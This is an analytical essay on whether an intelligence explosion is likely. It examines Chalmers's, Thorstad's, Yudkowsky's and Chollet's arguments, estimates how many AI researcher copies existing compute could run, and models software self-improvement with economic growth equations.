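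Whether the proportionality thesis holds also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose intelligence doubles each generation, going 2, 4, 8, 16. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 1, 2, 3, 4, with gains of 100, 50 and 33 per cent. The thesis is true on the first scale but not on the second. Chalmers concedes that any measure on which his argument works almost certainly has a rescaled version on which it fails. He answers that only measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence count, which is reasonable but makes the thesis hard to test.

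Chalmers also offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires only that there be some ability, perhaps programming, for which systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. An explosion in programming ability would matter to the rest of the world to the extent that other abilities increased with it, such as doing science, waging war or making peace. Chalmers thinks enough of them would increase to make the explosion interesting, but he leaves open how strongly they are correlated. This version suits current AI research better than the original, since companies can measure programming ability far more easily than general intelligence.

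Chalmers's 2012 reply repeats a parody suggested by a teacher at a talk in Berkeley. If we taught someone to teach better than any existing teacher, this "superteacher" could produce even better teachers, since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, because we don't know how to produce a superteacher, a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and human brains can absorb only so much. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form can't make an argument convincing by itself. Good's argument also needs the relevant facts about designing AI to differ from those about teaching.

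### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad questions those facts. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, and focuses on how fast intelligence would grow after that. He first argues that sustained, accelerating growth over several orders of magnitude is rare, so the claim that intelligence will grow this way has a low prior probability and needs strong evidence.

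Chalmers offered little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He wrote that even among humans, a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can be the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when researchers had not yet used up the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so the example is about design ability, not intelligence. It is also not obvious that the difference in design ability was small, or that Turing's machine could design anything itself. These criticisms seem right, and the example cannot support the thesis.

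Thorstad also gives reasons to expect the gains to shrink, and Chalmers had complained that such reasons were missing from the earlier debate. None of the 26 commentaries focused on the proportionality thesis, although Chalmers suspected that the success of his argument depended largely on it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott came closest when he observed that ever smaller increases may reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument stipulates a minimum gain at every step, so McDermott had described how a premise could be false but had given no reason to think it was. McDermott also doubted that anyone could extend a single method without limit. Chalmers agreed, but said he needed only one modest extension, from AI to AI+, after which more intelligent systems would keep finding new methods.

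Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Semiconductor research has followed the same course. Thorstad argues that the easy ideas run out no matter who does the research, so replacing human researchers with AI will not help.

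Improvements do get harder to find, but the amplification premise is about designers who get better as this happens. If every new 10 per cent improvement takes 10 per cent more design ability than the last, designers who are 10 per cent better each time will keep up. The figures for drugs and crops measure how fast the problem gets harder for human researchers, whose ability hardly changed over the period, but not how fast researchers could improve. Thorstad himself defines falling research productivity in terms of a fixed amount of research input, and he acknowledges that some of the models used to argue for an explosion already include it. The objection shows that the proportionality thesis needs a number to support it, but doesn't show that the number is too low.

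Thorstad's next objection is that one slow component can limit the speed of a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be cut to nothing but the last tenth can't be reduced, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Fixed manufacturing times limit the hardware loop in the same way. This supports Thorstad's conclusion, in the body of his paper, that a bottleneck would slow the growth. But in his summary he writes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion, which doesn't follow, since research limited to ten times its old pace would still do a decade's work in a year.

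His evidence for physical limits comes from chips. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if engineers push more energy through them, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers had already agreed that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource and that physics limits how far intelligence can increase. Chalmers claims only that the human brain is nowhere near that limit. Since the amplification premise is not about chips, the end of Moore's law is evidence against it only if designing better AI depends on better chips.

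Thorstad's last objection is that computing power can grow much faster than what computers achieve with it. In computer chess, exponential growth in computing power produced only steady gains in rating. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that found the same pattern in Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

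This is a good reason not to infer intelligence from hardware, and it counts heavily against forecasts that do. It weakens Chalmers's argument less, because he never assumed that intelligence rises in step with computing power. It would still matter if AI designers mostly improved things like speed, memory and depth of search. Each proportionate gain in those would then yield a smaller gain in intelligence, and the improvements from one generation of AI to the next would dwindle.

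Chalmers has a fallback argument in case better designs run out. In his 2012 reply he imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Even if no part of it were more intelligent than a person, he says, it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog. But five years is about 158 million seconds, so each of the hundreds of minds would have to run about 158 million times as fast as a human. This would take an immense amount of hardware, while the original argument didn't depend on any particular quantity.

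### Evidence from human evolution

The proportionality thesis would be more credible if some process had already raised intelligence many times over without steeply falling returns. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed human evolution as an example of such a process.

Yudkowsky compares the problem to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A reactor's behaviour depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late. Without that delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Yudkowsky uses k loosely to mean how much further intelligence each gain in intelligence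 produces. He calls the outcome a fizzle when k is below 1, combustion when it is just above 1, and an explosion when it is well above 1 and each round of improvement is quick.

Yudkowsky's evidence that k could be high is that natural selection, which has no foresight, kept improving our ancestors' brains without any sign of slowing down. Human brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The methods of natural selection stayed essentially the same throughout. Yudkowsky then imagines "folding in" this curve, so that the intelligence produced so far does the work of improvement in place of natural selection. Since a roughly constant process produced roughly steady gains, a process that becomes more powerful with each gain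 should produce accelerating progress.

Brain size is a second line of evidence. A human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If further thinking were of little use, a mutation that let a smaller brain do the same thinking would have led brains to shrink and save energy. Human brains grew instead, so better mental "software" must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. More efficient light bulbs, for example, can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

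A sceptic can reply that selection for intelligence may have intensified over time, so that steady gains hide falling returns. Yudkowsky accepts that the pressure probably rose but argues that population genetics limits how far returns can have fallen. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a whole population of size N, and needs about 2 × ln(N)/s generations to do it. In a population of 10,000, a mutation worth 1 per cent has a 2 per cent chance and takes about 1,840 generations, while one worth 0.1 per cent has a 0.2 per cent chance and takes about 18,400. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees, so if improvements to the brain had become worth very little, most would have disappeared. However, the limit applies to reproductive success. If people strongly preferred mates who were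 even slightly cleverer, small gains in intelligence could have brought large gains in fitness, and Yudkowsky admits that this would weaken his case.

The great leap may also have happened because of language, in a way that can't be repeated. Humans reached the Moon and chimpanzees did not, but no single human brain could have done it without the knowledge that speech and writing let people build up across millions of minds and many centuries. Yudkowsky replies that we may be only slightly past this threshold, since people still pass on skills slowly through speech, while AI systems could copy a complete skill from one to another. But he also argues that going from no sharing of knowledge to a little might bring most of the benefit, leaving much less to gain from sharing it perfectly. He leaves the question open, and the fossil record can't resolve it.

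The evolutionary argument refutes one common form of scepticism, that every gain in intelligence requires a vast increase in hardware, because this was false all the way from ape to human. It is far from a measurement of k. Nobody has a scale for comparing the mental gains of two million years ago with those of two hundred thousand years ago, and Yudkowsky himself says that little can be inferred from the evolutionary record about the exact returns on bigger brains. The record also stops at the human level, which is where the amplification premise begins. Yudkowsky knows of no reason why improvement should become much harder just above that level, and neither does anyone else, but this is weaker than evidence that it stays easy.

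Yudkowsky wanted his case to be independent of Moore's law, and he thought it pointless to predict AI by adding up computing power. He left chip factories out for an economic reason. An investment that returns 1.001-fold every hour, with the proceeds reinvested, returns about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than one that returns 100-fold once a year. An AI that could choose would therefore rewrite its own code or rent more machines long before it waited for a new generation of chips. He also thought it possible that an AI design with a k below 1 could go above it by running on far more computers, much as adding uranium can push a reactor's k above 1. His explosion could start in a world where chips had stopped improving, provided that plenty of them had already been built.

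### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argued against the idea on different grounds in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky quoted and answered the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argues that general intelligence does not exist. In his view, a mind is always specialised for a particular body, upbringing and environment, so improving the brain alone achieves little, just as a factory gains little from a faster conveyor belt if everything around it stays the same. As evidence, he points out that children who grow up without human company do not develop ordinary human abilities, and that people with extraordinarily high IQs do not take over the world. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving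 method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems.

The no free lunch theorem gives Chollet little support, because it covers all possible problems, including those of worlds where the past gives no clue to the future, and we don't live in such a world. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Laplace's rule for predicting coin tosses. After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives a probability of about two thirds that the next toss will be heads. It works for a coin with any bias and loses very little if the coin is fair. People are more general still, since they will also notice when heads and tails strictly alternate. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and humans have a lot of it. Astronauts coped on the Moon, for example, though evolution never prepared us for it. People with very high IQs have brains of ordinary size running at ordinary speed, so the small difference between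 them and everyone else doesn't limit what machines could do.

Chollet has a stronger point when he says that minds need experience of the world. Yudkowsky agrees that they need some, but denies that it has to be slow to acquire. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that began with only the rules of Go and surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself. The example is less general than he suggests. A game of Go takes a computer little time and compute, so it can play millions, and the rules determine who won. An AI researcher must run real experiments, which take more of both. Yudkowsky sees no sharp difference between the two cases and asks critics to produce one, and the time and compute that experiments need are a plausible candidate.

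Chollet's other main claim is that recursive improvement is already common and produces no explosion. Better robots build better robots, empires use their conquests to conquer more, and scientists use the results of science. He argues that science is perhaps the nearest thing we have to a self-improving AI, and that its progress has been linear. Physics advanced about as far between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before, despite new tools.

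Yudkowsky answers that the world economy has grown exponentially, which disproves the general claim that recursive systems cannot. This is correct, but steady exponential growth is only what he calls "combustion". He broadly concedes that science has progressed linearly in recent decades and blames bureaucracy, which he would not expect to affect a single unified AI. He gives no evidence for this explanation. Thorstad's explanation, that the easy discoveries were made first, fits the same facts, and data support it.

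The exchange is most useful on whether human brains limit progress in AI. Chollet wrote that they had never been a significant bottleneck in designing it. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but still had to wait for their computers. He guesses that progress might speed up fiftyfold, whereas giving today's researchers computers a thousand times faster would speed it up fivefold at most. His case would look much weaker if these figures were reversed. Both are guesses about things that people can measure, unlike the question of whether intelligence is general.

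### Acceleration without a self-improving machine

Some economists expect growth to accelerate without assuming that any machine designs a better version of itself. In Michael Kremer's 1993 model of population and technology over the past million years, more people have more ideas, which improve technology and so feed more people. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, and population is always as large as technology can feed, then the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. This produces hyperbolic growth, the pattern Heinz von Foerster had found in the historical data.

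The loop broke in the twentieth century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children and extra wealth no longer led to more people. AI might restore it, since a wealthy society can always buy more computers and run more artificial workers on them. These workers don't need to be smarter than we are, but they need a growing supply of hardware that is cheap enough for their work to pay for it. This route to acceleration therefore depends more on computers than Chalmers's does.

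Robin Hanson, another economist, sees history as periods of steady growth separated by sudden jumps in the growth rate. He estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, about every 1,000 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years after industrialization. Growth became 250 times faster at the first transition and nearly 70 times faster at the second. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Yudkowsky cites a forecast by Hanson of a doubling time between a month and a year, and a separate model in which computers running simulated human brains replace skilled workers and the economy doubles within months.

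Two transitions are a very small sample for predicting a third. Yudkowsky complains that everyone picks a different stretch of history and considers the choice obvious. Hanson compares AI to farming and industry, Kurzweil compares it to Moore's law, and one online commentator compared it to prophecies of a new world, which have all failed so far. Yudkowsky also thinks a forecast as exact as "between a month and a year" requires more knowledge than anyone has.

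Hanson found Chalmers's conclusion too weak to be interesting, because ordinary progress would produce superintelligence eventually. Average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade, and culture was developing too. Chalmers replied that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people cleverer than anyone alive today, but not people as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Growth has accelerated before, which makes acceleration less outlandish than Thorstad's low prior probability suggests, but this history gives little idea of how intelligent the machines would become.

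### Defeaters and the place of hardware

The equivalence and extension premises are reasonably secure. Human brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible, and people know how to extend machine learning. The amplification premise is an empirical claim, though it sounds philosophical. Whether it holds depends on how quickly the gains shrink from one generation of AI to the next. Gains that shrink by 2 per cent per generation lead to superintelligence, while gains that shrink by 10 per cent lead to a machine less than three times as capable as its designers. Turing, our hominid ancestors and the history of the economy are all too remote from AI research to establish the actual rate.

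The proviso about defeaters is harder to judge. Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was a lack of will. People might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ might see that creating a successor was not in its own interest. When he raised the idea of a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to stop the research, for fear that a foreign power would succeed first.

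Chalmers also counts a shortage of resources as a defeater, though he admits in a footnote that the line is blurry between a system being prevented from using an ability and never having had it. A shortage of compute is a borderline case. If an AI could design a better successor but lacked the machines to test its ideas, Chalmers could classify the shortage as a defeater, and his argument would remain sound even though no explosion took place. So the argument doesn't depend on a hardware trend, but it assumes that the designers will have whatever hardware they need.

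## How many AI researchers today's computers could run

The AI designers in Chalmers's argument need computers, and a great many already exist. Once a company has one AI system that can do a researcher's work, it can run copies of it on every suitable machine it owns. Nobody can multiply human experts this way, because every new scientist has to learn from scratch. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) treats copying as one of the main mechanisms of an explosion. If one AI became a world expert in some field, its owners could copy it and have a whole team of experts at once.

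This copying argument requires a lot of hardware to exist already when the first such system works, but the hardware doesn't have to improve afterwards.

### Hardware overhang

The later the software for human-level AI arrives, the more copies of it computers will be able to run. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, expected this hardware overhang if software proved harder than hardware. Suppose a laboratory could just afford to run one human-level AI today if the software existed. If each dollar buys 30 per cent more computation every year, the same budget will run 14 copies if the software arrives in ten years, 190 if it arrives in twenty, and about 2,600 if it arrives in thirty. If chips stopped improving in the twentieth year, the laboratory could still run 190 copies when the software arrived in the thirtieth.

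Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made the same argument in 2012 and added that the copies could soon outnumber people. An overhang can also appear quickly. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* defines it as a situation in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. If a better method runs the same AI on a hundredth of the hardware, existing computers can immediately run a hundred times as many copies.

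Sandberg concluded in *Why early singularities are softer* that it is hard to argue coherently for an explosion that is both late and smooth. As evidence that software is the obstacle, he noted that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. He inferred that progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten. This weakens his argument, because if extra human researchers help so little, extra AI researchers may not help much either. Slow software progress lets a large overhang build up, but it is also a reason to expect less from that overhang, unless the copies think faster or better than people.

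The argument also depends on human-level AI arriving in one step, but companies have put partly capable systems to work as they appeared. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by June 2026 the heaviest users inside the company regularly got more than 60 hours of work a day out of Codex, its coding agent, by running several agents in parallel. Companies are therefore using up some of the overhang before any system can do a researcher's whole job, which makes a sudden jump less likely.

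### Training a model and running it

Shulman and Sandberg expected little overhang if the first human-level AI needed nearly all the hardware its makers could afford. Today's leading systems need enormous clusters of chips for training, but running one copy takes far fewer. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts blog guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 10,000 graphics chips, and that the finished model could run on about eight. If so, the training cluster could have run about 1,250 copies of the model, each serving many conversations at once.

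The gap widens as models grow. A developer who makes a model three times as large normally trains it on three times as much text, so training takes nine times as much computation but running the model takes only three times as much. The cluster that trains the larger model can therefore run three times as many copies of its model as the cluster that trained the smaller one could.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and generating a token takes about two. In the time it took to train a model, the same chips could therefore generate three times as many tokens as the model learned from. If the model learned from 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, the chips could generate 500 billion a day. Chan and colleagues use a figure of half a million tokens for a day's research, which would make this the work of a million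 researchers. Chips usually run further below their top speed when generating text than when training, so the total might be several times smaller.

An overhang is still plausible because training a system takes more compute than running a copy of it. Shulman and Sandberg's argument instead required a breakthrough that arrives decades late.

### From tokens to researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an AI workforce by dividing the number of tokens a company can generate in a day by the number that corresponds to one researcher's day of work. They estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. Their figure for a researcher's day is 5 × 10^5 tokens, the average that AI models produced in tests where they worked on AI research problems for up to eight hours. The result is 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ.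 They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025, which estimates the daily token count in two ways. The first starts from hardware. OpenAI then had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed between 100 and 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second starts from use. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, and adding a quarter for customers who connect their own software to the models brings the total to 20 trillion tokens. It is reassuring that this falls within the first range, but it also shows that customers were already using much of the capacity,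 so OpenAI could assign all its digital workers to research only if it stopped serving those customers.

The number of tokens in a working day is much harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, which Epoch AI converts to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. However, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person one hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a full day. Epoch AI combines the two approaches and estimates 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It also calculates, in the style of Moravec, that the same chips could run only about 100,000 brains if a brain performs 10^15 operations per second.

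The table below keeps output at 10^13 tokens a day and varies the number of tokens needed for a day's research. The last column uses $10 per million tokens, the price Epoch AI gives for GPT-5's output.

| Tokens per researcher-day | AI researchers | Cost of each per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^4 | 200 million | $0.50 |
| 5 × 10^5 | 20 million | $5 |
| 5 × 10^6 | 2 million | $50 |
| 5 × 10^7 | 200,000 | $500 |
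| 5 × 10^8 | 20,000 | $5,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier companies together employ about 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. Today's computers would be limited to that many AI researchers only if a day's research took a billion tokens, 2,000 times the central estimate.

These totals count days of work, so fewer workers could supply them by working faster. At 100 tokens per second, an AI produces half a million tokens, or one day's work, in about 83 minutes. About 1.2 million copies running at once, each doing 17 days' work every 24 hours, would then do the work of the 20 million researchers.

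### What an expert-level system would cost to run

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. There is some reason to doubt this, because the half-million figure comes from models that were not quite experts. In the same tests, human specialists narrowly outscored the best agents when both had eight hours. A system that could replace those specialists might be larger or have to think for longer.

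Larger models also need scarcer machines. Nesov argues in a series of forum posts, *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, that models with trillions of parameters run efficiently only on groups of linked chips with several terabytes of fast memory, and that Nvidia's systems were about a year behind what the largest models needed. Counting all the chips a company owns may therefore overstate how many copies of its best model it can run.

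METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, proposes a more direct test called the "expenditure horizon" (METR, 2026). This is the budget beyond which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. If agents do well on small budgets but fall behind on large ones, no fixed number of tokens equals a day of a researcher's work, and the estimate is too high for long and difficult projects.

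But the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, according to estimates cited by Chan and colleagues. Even at the slowest rate, a system that was a hundred times too expensive would become affordable in a little over two years. Some of the fall came from cheaper hardware, so the wait would be longer if chips stopped improving.

The assumption may well be wrong for the first expert-level system, but the copying argument can hold even if the error is large. If the system cost a hundred times as much to run as Chan and colleagues assume, one company could still run 200,000 AI researchers. If it cost a thousand times as much, the company could run 20,000, at $5,000 a day each, and hiring people might be cheaper.

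### Why a million copies don't bring a million times the progress

As long as AI can't do every research task, the number of human researchers limits what the copies can achieve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives research capacity with unlimited compute as L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)). L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ, between 0 and 1, is how easily extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. With 1,000 people, an AI that can do 90 per cent of the tasks, and σ close to 0, capacity can rise to that of 10,000 researchers at most, because all 1,000 people can move to the remaining tenth of the work. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 100,000. With 99 per cent of tasks automated, the two ceilings are 100,000 and 10 million, so even then most of a 20-million-strong AI workforce would add little.

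Full automation removes that ceiling but not the problem of dividing up the work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) begins by distinguishing goods from ideas. A factory that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many robots, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery. More researchers help only if they can split the work into different useful parts, do them at the same time and combine the results.

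Standard growth models allow for some wasted effort, but assume that every doubling of the research workforce speeds up progress by the same percentage. If that percentage is 41, going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million makes progress a hundred times as fast, and a large enough workforce could produce any speed. Trammell finds this implausible, because no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. In his model, effective research effort is either the number of researchers available or the number that existing "parallelization technology" can put to use, whichever is smaller. If that technology can use only 200,000 researchers, the other 19.8 million contribute nothing, and the speed-up in the example falls from a hundredfold to tenfold.

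Part of the ceiling comes from steps that must be done in sequence. More chips allow a laboratory to run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten an experiment in which each computation needs the previous result. Thorstad's point about slow components applies here. Kale (2019), in *Scalability*, notes that if 99 per cent of a program can run in parallel, 100 processors make it only about 50 times as fast. Copies that think 17 times as fast as people could also speed up the remaining 1 per cent if it consists of thinking, but not if it consists of waiting for a training run.

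The difficulty of coordination accounts for the rest of the ceiling. A million researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and spread across promising directions. AI researchers have an advantage here because every new copy starts with the same knowledge and can immediately read the others' code and records. Trammell expects a large, one-time gain from this. But identical copies share blind spots. He suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr. Developers may eventually learn to make the copies think differently.

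If the ceiling rises as fast as the AI workforce, the usual forecasts don't change. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology the researchers are improving, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks automating research will probably still lead to a technological explosion, but hardly anyone has tried to measure how quickly the ceiling can rise.

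A large parallel effort by AI agents can produce only a small gain. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents spent two weeks on a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They made about 10,000 runs and cut the human record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2 per cent. METR estimates very roughly that each further 1 per cent in the NanoGPT speedrun costs $2,500 in human labour. If that held for this version of the contest, the same gain would have cost about $5,000 in human labour. But the trial didn't compare small and large teams of agents, so the small gain may only mean that people had already found most of the improvements. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, to see when new members start to duplicate the others' work.

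### Sandberg's list of limiting factors

Loosemore and Goertzel were far more optimistic. They wrote their essay in reply to possible limits that Sandberg had posted on a mailing list: economic growth, investment, gathering data by experiment, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth, and speed-of-light delays. They expected governments and companies to invest heavily in any AI that came close to the human level, and the industry's recent spending supports that expectation. They also argued that brain signals are so slow that an electronic equivalent of the brain could run about a thousand times faster before the speed of light mattered.

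On experiments, Loosemore and Goertzel point out that laboratories complain about a shortage of good scientists, not about how long physical processes take. It would be a strange coincidence if research had reached the limits of talent and experimental speed at the same time. This is a good reason to think that more researchers would speed up research, but it doesn't show by how much. A limit at ten times the present pace would involve no coincidence, and millions of AI copies would reach it almost at once. On bandwidth, they say that AIs would rarely have to wait for one another because research splits into many separate problems, an assumption Trammell questions.

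Two of their replies work only if hardware keeps improving. If the first human-level AI needed a supercomputer, they thought a massive effort might build hundreds of such machines within a couple of years, but not a million. The explosion would then start slowly and speed up as hardware became cheaper. If the AI's software was too complex for it to improve, it could "leave the software alone and develop faster hardware".

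## Whether software progress can sustain its own acceleration

If hardware stops improving, AI systems that do research can still make their own software more efficient, so that more copies of them run on the same hardware. But each improvement is harder to find than the last. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger, and most of the recent forecasts use a single equation from economics to compare the two.

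### The growth equation

The equation goes back to a 1995 model of technological growth by the economist Charles Jones. Chan and colleagues use the form dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. A is easiest to picture as efficiency. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. E is research effort, roughly the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because some of them duplicate others' work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

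Dividing both sides by A gives the relative growth rate of software quality, E^λ / A^β. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the one before.

While people do the research, E rises only when companies hire more researchers. Once AI does all of it, E is the available computing power times the software's efficiency, so on fixed hardware E rises in proportion to A. Putting this into the equation gives a growth rate of c × A^(λ−β), where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves, and if λ is smaller, growth slows. This is Ord's general equation with p equal to 1 + λ − β. Ord points out that Solomonoff and Moravec had made the same substitution when they modelled AI researchers working on chips.

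Forecasters usually ask whether the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. They prefer this ratio because they can estimate it from history. If software quality (A) and research effort (E) both grow at steady rates, the growth rate of A, E^λ / A^β, can stay constant only if A doubles r times for each doubling of E. The years in which people did the research therefore provide evidence about r. If r is 1.5, doubling all the research ever done makes the software 2.8 times as efficient. An automated workforce would then also be 2.8 times as large, and would need less time for the next doubling than for the last.

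### Two worked cases

Chan and colleagues illustrate the equation with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The exponents differ by 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

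For comparison, if λ = 0.8 and β = 1.0, then r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last (a factor of 2^0.2). The table shows both cases, with times in months.

| Doubling | Length if r = 1.39 | Total time | Length if r = 0.8 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 5.9 | 15.6 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 30.3 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 10.3 | 49.6 |
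| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 13.6 | 75.1 |

In the first case, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months, between the eighth and ninth doublings. If nothing intervened, software quality in the model would become infinite less than two months later.

In the second case, the loop fizzles out, but software still improves about 500-fold over the nine doublings. This takes a little over six years, compared with about three years and four months at a constant pace.

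The two cases look nearly the same at first. After three doublings they are only five months apart, and the error in any measurement of software quality could hide most of that difference. An observer might need to watch a year or more of fully automated research to tell which case applies.

### Estimates of r

In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software by comparing growth in research effort with growth in efficiency. Their best data were for computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Their other estimates of r ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson relied heavily on these figures in 2025 to argue that AI progress could accelerate after full automation even on fixed hardware.

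Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three branches of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each branch, using counts from OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work. Chan and colleagues, however, describe the measure as the number of authors. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software quality, so they assumed that quality had improved at a constant pace. They then used Bayesian statistics, starting with a broad range of plausible values and narrowing it using the data.

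The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models have the highest central estimate and the only 90 per cent interval wholly above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two branches run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so the data there are compatible with a loop that fizzles out and also with one that accelerates faster than in the first case above.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure that doesn't depend on papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Compute accounted for roughly two thirds of research costs, so they gave it two thirds of the weight, which implies that research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year. Software efficiency therefore doubled 1.59 times a year and research effort 1.66 times, and the ratio of the two, r, is 0.96.

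Cunningham and colleagues get almost the same answer from similar reasoning. They take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to be tripling every year, so their return to research, r, is 1, exactly at the threshold. This figure depends on the estimate of past algorithmic progress. If effort tripled every year but efficiency only doubled, r would be 0.63. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for the whole training process, r would be 2.1.

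The last two estimates count compute as part of research effort, whereas the counts of papers and researchers do not. This matters because the software loop multiplies the researchers but does not add compute. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, in a simple model where research needs both, holding compute fixed would cut each of their estimates to about a third of its value, putting them all below 1.

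### Papers as a measure of research

Counting papers in one field leaves out ideas that come from other fields. Computer vision researchers, for example, developed residual connections, which language models use to let information skip layers. Figures from a single company such as OpenAI have the same weakness, because its staff learn from academic research that the company didn't fund.

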